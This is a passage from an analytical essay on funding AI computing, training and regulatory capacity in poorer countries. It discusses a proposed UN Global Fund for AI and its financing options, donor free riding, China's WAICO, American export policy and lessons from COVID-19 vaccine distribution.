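Some of the benefit also goes to suppliers. Davies and Vipra call this "value capture", and warn that vouchers may simply subsidise companies that already dominate the market. Several Chinese cities have offered vouchers that cut the cost of computing by 40 to 50 per cent. Such vouchers bring in new users if suppliers have spare machines, but if every machine is already busy, suppliers can raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy.

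Managers can counter both problems through the terms of access. They could reserve some computing time for first-time applicants, give every newcomer a few hundred chip-hours to produce the early results that reviewers want, and require users to publish. Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions were to publish openly and to use particular licences, while few programmes asked for a share of later profits. EuroHPC expects researchers who receive free time to publish their results.

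### Idle machines

An idle cluster costs almost as much as a busy one. If a chip and its share of the building cost $30,000 and last five years, they cost about 68 cents an hour whether or not the chip is working. Each hour of useful work therefore costs more when the chip is used less.

| Share of hours in use | Cost per hour used |
|---|---|
| 80% | $0.86 |
| 50% | $1.37 |
| 34% | $2.01 |
| 20% | $3.42 |

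At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, owning the chip costs more than renting one if it is in use less than about a third of the time. Electricity and staff costs raise that threshold.

Local governments and companies in China rushed to build AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese press reports in early 2025 estimated that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was unused. Some centres were in remote provinces with cheap power but few customers, and some operators had little experience of running AI hardware. Demand has since grown, but the capacity went unused even though China has plenty of engineers and a strong electricity supply. A country with neither should not assume that users will appear once the chips are installed.

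Unreliable power puts computing work at risk. In Nigeria, only a quarter of the installed generating capacity is available, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa, with steadier grids in North Africa, South Africa and Kenya. If a training job saves its state every six hours, a power cut at a random moment destroys three hours of work on average. Batteries and generators prevent this but add to costs.

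These facts show that idle capacity is a serious risk, but they do not establish whether donated clusters in poor countries usually stand idle. To find out, donors would need each cluster to publish how many hours its chips worked, for whom, and how many hours it lost to power cuts or a lack of staff. Renting computing first is sensible, because a government that gives its researchers cloud credits for a year will learn how much they use before it pays for a building.

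### Whether trained people stay

Experts in the UN's 2024 survey rated the difficulty of keeping trained people in poorer countries almost as high as the lack of compute. Data on researchers are consistent with that opinion. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2019 almost all the top researchers with first degrees from India were working or studying abroad. By 2022 about a fifth had stayed in India.

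NeurIPS authors are among the most mobile workers in the world, so officials who take a six-month course in testing AI products may be much more likely to stay. Modest losses still add up. If a ministry trains 100 people and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, it has

100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51

of them after three years. People who leave may go on to useful work at a local company or university, so the country does not lose the whole benefit. But the ministry does, and it is the ministry that has to inspect the next product.

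Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, hired more than 100 technical staff within two years, partly by offering salaries well above normal civil service rates. The institute's growth shows that a government can build expertise quickly if it has the money and an attractive mission. Few poor countries could match those salaries. The twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied all depended on temporary funding, which gives trained evaluators good reason to look for other jobs.

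Even staff who stay may not be able to change anything. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews 72 works on how institutions turn AI resources into usable capacity. It distinguishes owning technology from being able to recognise a mistake, get the evidence to someone with authority, and switch to an alternative. For example, a regulator's engineers may discover that a hospital's AI system misses cancers, but the regulator may have no other system to replace it with.

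Tran then examined OECD, International Monetary Fund and World Bank indicators for the United States, China and France, and found that they leave this kind of correction largely unmeasured. The indicators cover resources and policies much better than what happens after something goes wrong. Counts of people trained have the same limitation. A better test of a training programme would be whether, two years later, its graduates were still in their jobs and had rejected a faulty product, rewritten a bad contract or made a supplier fix a fault.

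## Who would pay, and who would control what is provided

Regulators who can reject a faulty product must be paid long after their training ends, and many of the countries that need them most cannot afford them. In July 2025 the Secretary-General sent the General Assembly a plan to fund such costs. The United Nations report that sorted countries into tiers of AI maturity also proposed a Global Fund for AI, with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help a group of countries move from the lowest tier to the next over two to four years.

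Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the fund's money, and all contributions would be voluntary. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of recipient countries and others would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a hearing without letting commercial interests dominate. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and would close once it had met its goals.

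The plan leaves open the hardest questions about control: how many seats recipients would have on the committee, and whether they could block a decision. It also calls for financial reports only on the fund's overall spending, which could make it hard to compare what each country received with what it achieved.

### How far the money would go

The United Nations counts 92 vulnerable states, a category that covers the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The table divides the fund equally among three possible groups of recipients, before any overheads.

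| Recipients | Each country's share of $1 billion | Each country's share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A first group of 20 countries | $50 million | $150 million |
| The 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that other programmes may miss | $21 million | $63 million |
| All 92 vulnerable states | $11 million | $33 million |

If the fund spread $1 billion over all 92 states and four years, each would get about $2.7 million a year. Fifty staff at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million of that. At $2 per chip-hour, the rest would pay for about 70 chips running day and night, with nothing left for electricity, data or administration. That budget is enough to adapt existing models and start a small testing team. With $150 million, a country could build something much more durable, but then only 20 countries would benefit.

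These sums are tiny compared with what the industry spends. *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, a speech António Guterres gave in New Delhi in February 2026, set a target of $3 billion and called it less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company. This is true only of the few companies with annual revenues above $300 billion. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest roughly $650 billion during the year, most of it in AI. At that rate, they would spend $3 billion in less than two days.

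The comparison shows that the world could easily afford the fund, but not that the fund would spend the money well. It is also little help in deciding who should pay, because the companies expect a return on their spending.

### Four ways to raise or release money

Aid budgets are under pressure, so the Secretary-General looked for other sources and borrowed several ideas from global health.

The first is a voluntary levy. Large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. If those transactions came to $2 trillion a year, the levy would raise between $200 million and $1 billion. Exchanges for cryptocurrencies and other digital assets could make similar donations.

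The main precedent is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, an agency that works to make treatments for diseases such as HIV and malaria cheaper and easier to get. According to the United Nations, the charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, so at the same pace the AI fund would need more than seven years to collect its first $1 billion. The amount matters less than the fact that technology platforms could decline to donate. Governments chose whether to introduce the ticket charge, but in France, which did, passengers have to pay it, and an airline can't undercut its rivals by opting out.

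Bonds could make future donor money available sooner. The model is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which funds vaccines through the health alliance Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, Gavi gets the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the facility's first five years.

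Suppose that donors pledge $100 million a year for 15 years and investors want 4 per cent interest. The bonds would raise about

$100 million × 11.1 = $1.11 billion

now, out of $1.5 billion that the donors eventually pay. The other $390 million is the price of having the money early. For vaccines the price can be worth paying, because a child who gets a vaccine this year cannot catch the disease next year. Early spending on chips is harder to justify. The Secretary-General suggests that bonds would suit data centres, but chips that last five years would be scrap for the last ten years of the donors' payments. Power lines and buildings last longer and would be a better match.

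Grants can also depend on results. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria releases money as programmes reach agreed targets. It has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, an average of about $2.8 billion a year, which is nearly as much as the highest total proposed for the AI fund. Committees in each country design the programmes, independent experts review them, and an inspector general investigates misuse of the money.

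AI capacity has no measure as good as those of a malaria programme, which can count the bed nets it has handed out and compare the number of cases before and after. The milestones that a United Nations report suggests for debt relief include training a certain number of people and writing a national strategy, and a government could do both without becoming any better at judging an AI product. The report also cites a German training course for officials, of whose graduates "over 87 per cent" are said to have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. One graduate does not implement a national strategy alone, so it is unclear what the figure measures. If the fund pays for results, it will need better measures, such as whether a regulator found faults and got them fixed. Strict targets could also penalise the countries with the fewest staff, which are the most likely to miss them.

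The last option is debt relief. A creditor would cancel part of what a country owes, and the country would invest an equivalent amount in AI. This helps if the country would otherwise have repaid in full, because money that was going abroad now pays for staff and equipment at home. But suppose the creditor cancels $50 million, of which the country would realistically have repaid only $20 million. If the country must then spend $50 million on AI, it spends $30 million more than it would have repaid, and that money might come from schools or clinics. Whether the swap is good for the country therefore depends on how much it would otherwise have repaid, and creditors have little reason to underestimate that amount.

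### Why voluntary payment leaves free riding in place

When contributions are voluntary, countries have no grounds to complain that a fund is unfair to them, and the fund can start as soon as a few donors are willing. But countries can also free ride by refusing to contribute.

Free riding matters here even though a ministry's chips are a private good, because donor governments, not the ministry, pay for them. If ten donors all want poorer countries to have basic AI capacity, each gets what it wants no matter who pays, and none can prevent the others from getting it too. The outcome they want is therefore a public good among the donors.

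Suppose the fund needs $1 billion and each of the ten governments values its complete success at $150 million. If all ten pay an equal share of $100 million, each comes out $50 million ahead. But one government's $100 million buys only a tenth of the result, which is worth $15 million to that government, so it is $85 million better off keeping its money, whatever the others do.

Real donors are not this calculating, and some give out of duty or for their reputation. Still, even well-established funds struggle to raise money. The Global Fund asked for $18 billion for its next three years, and in November 2025 donors pledged about $11 billion. The Global Fund could show donors a record of lives saved, which a new fund for AI would not have.

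Legally binding pledges, like those behind the vaccine bonds, can reduce the problem by at least stopping donors from dropping out once others have committed. A fund could also make every pledge conditional on the total reaching $1 billion, so that no donor risks paying into a fund that falls short. Donors also give more readily when they get something for themselves, as Olson's union members did with their cheap insurance. A government might gain influence over the recipient or customers for its companies, but both are easier to get by helping countries directly than by paying into a common fund.

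### What has happened since July 2025

The UN General Assembly has repeatedly discussed AI capacity but has not set up the fund. Its *Terms of reference and modalities* (August 2025) established the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources", and encouraged voluntary contributions only to help them function.

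The Assembly discussed money again that December, when it reviewed two decades of UN work on the information society. The G77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). The European Union and others preferred to rely on existing processes, and the final text mostly reflected their position. The *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* invited a task force under the International Telecommunication Union to study gaps in digital finance and report in 2027. It also called for an AI fellowship for government officials. Both measures are useful, but they cost far less than $1 billion.

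Another of the Advisory Body's proposals, a capacity development network, has got further. AI centres founded the UN-backed network in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) reports that members come from 19 countries and organisations, and that a centre at Fudan, in Shanghai, led the preparations together with institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere. The signatories, which also included institutions from Germany, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, plan shared courses and wider access to open computing and data. Because members contribute what they already have, the network could start without a large fund, but it can share only as much computing time as they are willing to give up.

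The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva the next day. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. By that measure, the meeting did much to correct the exclusion the Advisory Body had complained of in 2024.

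It did much less about money. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, asked participants to help establish the fund. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified in their summary. One is that sustained investment is essential to close the divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions, but none of the four specifies a sum or a fund.

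The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the Dialogue's main strength, which is that every country takes part. This gives the process a legitimacy that smaller groups lack, but so many governments can often agree only on proposals that none of them opposes. The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are to seek common understandings on priorities.

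In November 2026, sixteen months after the plan came out, Guterres told a summit on AI safety in Barbados that the fund was still a proposal, so there was nothing yet to pay into. He leaves office at the end of December. The summit closed by urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country basic computing power.

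The UN has a smaller fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), which dates from 2023. It has its own steering committee and planned to support the panel and the Dialogue in 2026. But the UN office that runs these processes depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* argues that the UN therefore needs clear rules for vetting donors, and that any new AI fund must guard against conflicts of interest. If a chip manufacturer helped pay for the fund, for example, it should have no say in which chips the fund buys.

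The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are already starting their joint "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). This suggests that at least some money for capacity can be found without a global fund, but the initiative does not help vulnerable states in the Pacific or the Caribbean.

### China's new organisation

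On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) confirms the number of signatories and calls the agreement a treaty.

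The founding members include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese business publication Caixin, also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the global South and a way to unite countries in developing and governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founding agreement commits members to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a natural development of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. China Economic Review describes it as an attempt to shape global rules outside the UN system. These accounts are compatible, because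 an organisation can endorse the UN's aims and still move decisions to a place where its host has more influence.

How much influence China will have depends on how members vote and who pays the budget, neither of which appears in Xinhua's reports. China's promises so far are modest. Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years for developing countries, which is roughly eight a year for each country if spread evenly over about 130. Training on that scale can help a ministry but will not by itself make it dependent on China. Chinese companies' open-weight models may matter more, since anyone can download them without joining an organization.

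Some WAICO members also work through the UN. Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Brazil are among its reported founders, and institutions from all three also signed up to the UN-backed network in Geneva.

### American exports and American objections

The United States offers AI to other countries mainly as a product. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies put together complete packages, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims were to keep American technology in the lead and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

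The administration rejects a governing role for the UN. Its AI Action Plan, published the same month, said that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of their standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He repeated the objection in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that bureaucracy would hold back adoption and that countries could achieve sovereignty by owning and using the best available technology. That month the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States said that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

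These objections concern governance, and a fund that paid for training and computers would not regulate anybody. But the Advisory Body had hoped that its fund would also encourage common templates for governing AI, so American officials would have some reason to connect the fund with governance. The fund could survive without American contributions, but it would have more trouble without American chips, since Nvidia and other American companies design most of the chips used for AI. Exporting them often requires US government approval, so Washington could limit what the fund bought even without a seat on its committee.

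The United States and China both cite a mix of generosity and national advantage as reasons for their offers, and competition between them may help recipients. A government with an offer from each can ask both for better terms, but only until it signs. If its hospitals' software, staff training and data formats all come from one supplier's package, switching later would cost far more than choosing the other supplier at the start. Poor countries with small markets may not receive a second offer.

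### Who owns the public good

People with very different interests now describe AI as a public good. IT-Online reports that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Global Dialogue, urged governments to start turning AI into "a global public good that benefits all of humanity". Xinhua wrote that WAICO would help make AI an international public good. Fudan University uses the same term for the courses and resources that China offers to developing countries.

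Critics argue that calling AI a public good can hide unequal power. Unlike a stable climate, AI models and data centres have owners, and the label may lead people to forget to ask who can raise the price or switch the AI off. Poor countries may then accept help that leaves them dependent, while the providers gain customers and data.

The dispute over COVID-19 vaccines is a good test of this criticism. In 2020 several leaders, including Xi, promised that a vaccine would be a global public good. The World Health Assembly applied the term more carefully, to "extensive immunization". This was correct in economic terms, because slowing the spread of a disease protects people everywhere, whereas a dose is a private good.

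COVID-19 vaccines went mostly to the countries that could pay. Rich countries signed contracts directly with manufacturers, some of them for several times as many doses as they had people. COVAX, the international programme that was supposed to share vaccines fairly, had to wait behind them. It then lost much of its supply when India, where its main manufacturer was based, restricted exports during a severe outbreak in 2021. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year but delivered less than half. Many of the donated doses were close to their expiry date, and poor countries had to refuse more than 100 million of them in December 2021 alone.

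In a separate dispute over the knowledge behind the vaccines, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization in October 2020 to suspend patents and other protections. Pharmaceutical companies and several rich governments replied that the real shortage was of factories and skilled staff. Members agreed on a narrower measure about vaccine patents in June 2022, when doses were already plentiful. Both sides had a point. Early in 2022 a South African company, Afrigen, reproduced Moderna's vaccine from published information, which showed that others could use the knowledge but also how long it took them without Moderna's help.

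Local production did not guarantee local control either. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson sent Europe millions of vaccine doses bottled at a South African factory, while most South Africans were still unvaccinated. The South African government had given up its right to restrict exports when it signed its contract with the company.

Chip-hours for AI are scarce, as vaccine doses were, and a foreign-owned data centre in Nairobi could serve customers in Frankfurt first. An open-weight model, like the published vaccine sequence, is free to use for anyone with the equipment and staff. But dependence on AI could last longer than dependence on vaccines, because a hospital that relies on a model running abroad needs the connection every day, while people needed doses far less often. However, many ministries can already do useful work with small models on their own computers, and no country could make a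 vaccine with such ordinary equipment.

The critics are right about models and machines, where talk of public goods can distract from who owns them. Their argument applies less to published safety research, because a country that has copied a paper or a test can keep it whatever the publisher does later. But power still affects which research gets done, and a fund run from a few rich countries might never pay for tests in Khmer.

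### Sharing control through the rules

Supporters of a common fund reply that its rules can give recipients a real say. The Global Fund's board has twenty votes, ten for donors and ten for recipient governments and civil society. A decision normally needs two thirds of each group, so four votes on the recipients' side can block it. On a committee of 15 that decided by simple majority, three representatives of recipient countries could lose every vote. The Secretary-General recommends "balanced representation" for grants modelled on the Global Fund, which is closer to the Global Fund's arrangement, but leaves the numbers to later negotiation.

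Committee seats matter most when the fund is deciding whom to help, but after that a country's independence depends more on its contracts. The United Nations suggests that companies could offer recipients cheap or at-cost services and gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in return. A ministry might reasonably accept such an offer, but it should find out the normal price first, because it will have to pay that price or leave when the discount ends. The fund could insist on contracts that let recipients switch suppliers, keep their data and take their adapted models with them. The South Centre goes further and wants governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others use their data and receive a share of the gains. A strict version could backfire if it stopped countries from pooling recordings of a language they share.

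Another kind of control is the power to cut off a company's models in an emergency. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked at the summit in November whether her government should have this power, and she said that it had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. It would protect a small state from a system that had gone wrong, but not from a supplier that cut off the state's access. For that, the state needs a tested alternative, such as an open-weight model on its own machines, even if it is worse than the usual service.

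Alternatives cost money to maintain, and the proposed fund is temporary. A country that used $2.7 million a year to hire staff and rent chips would have to cover that amount from its own budget after four years or lose most of what it had gained. Recipients could vote to prepare for this, for instance by having the fund reduce its payments gradually and prioritize salaries over hardware. But their votes could not keep the fund going, because a donor that is outvoted on the committee can still decide not to contribute again.
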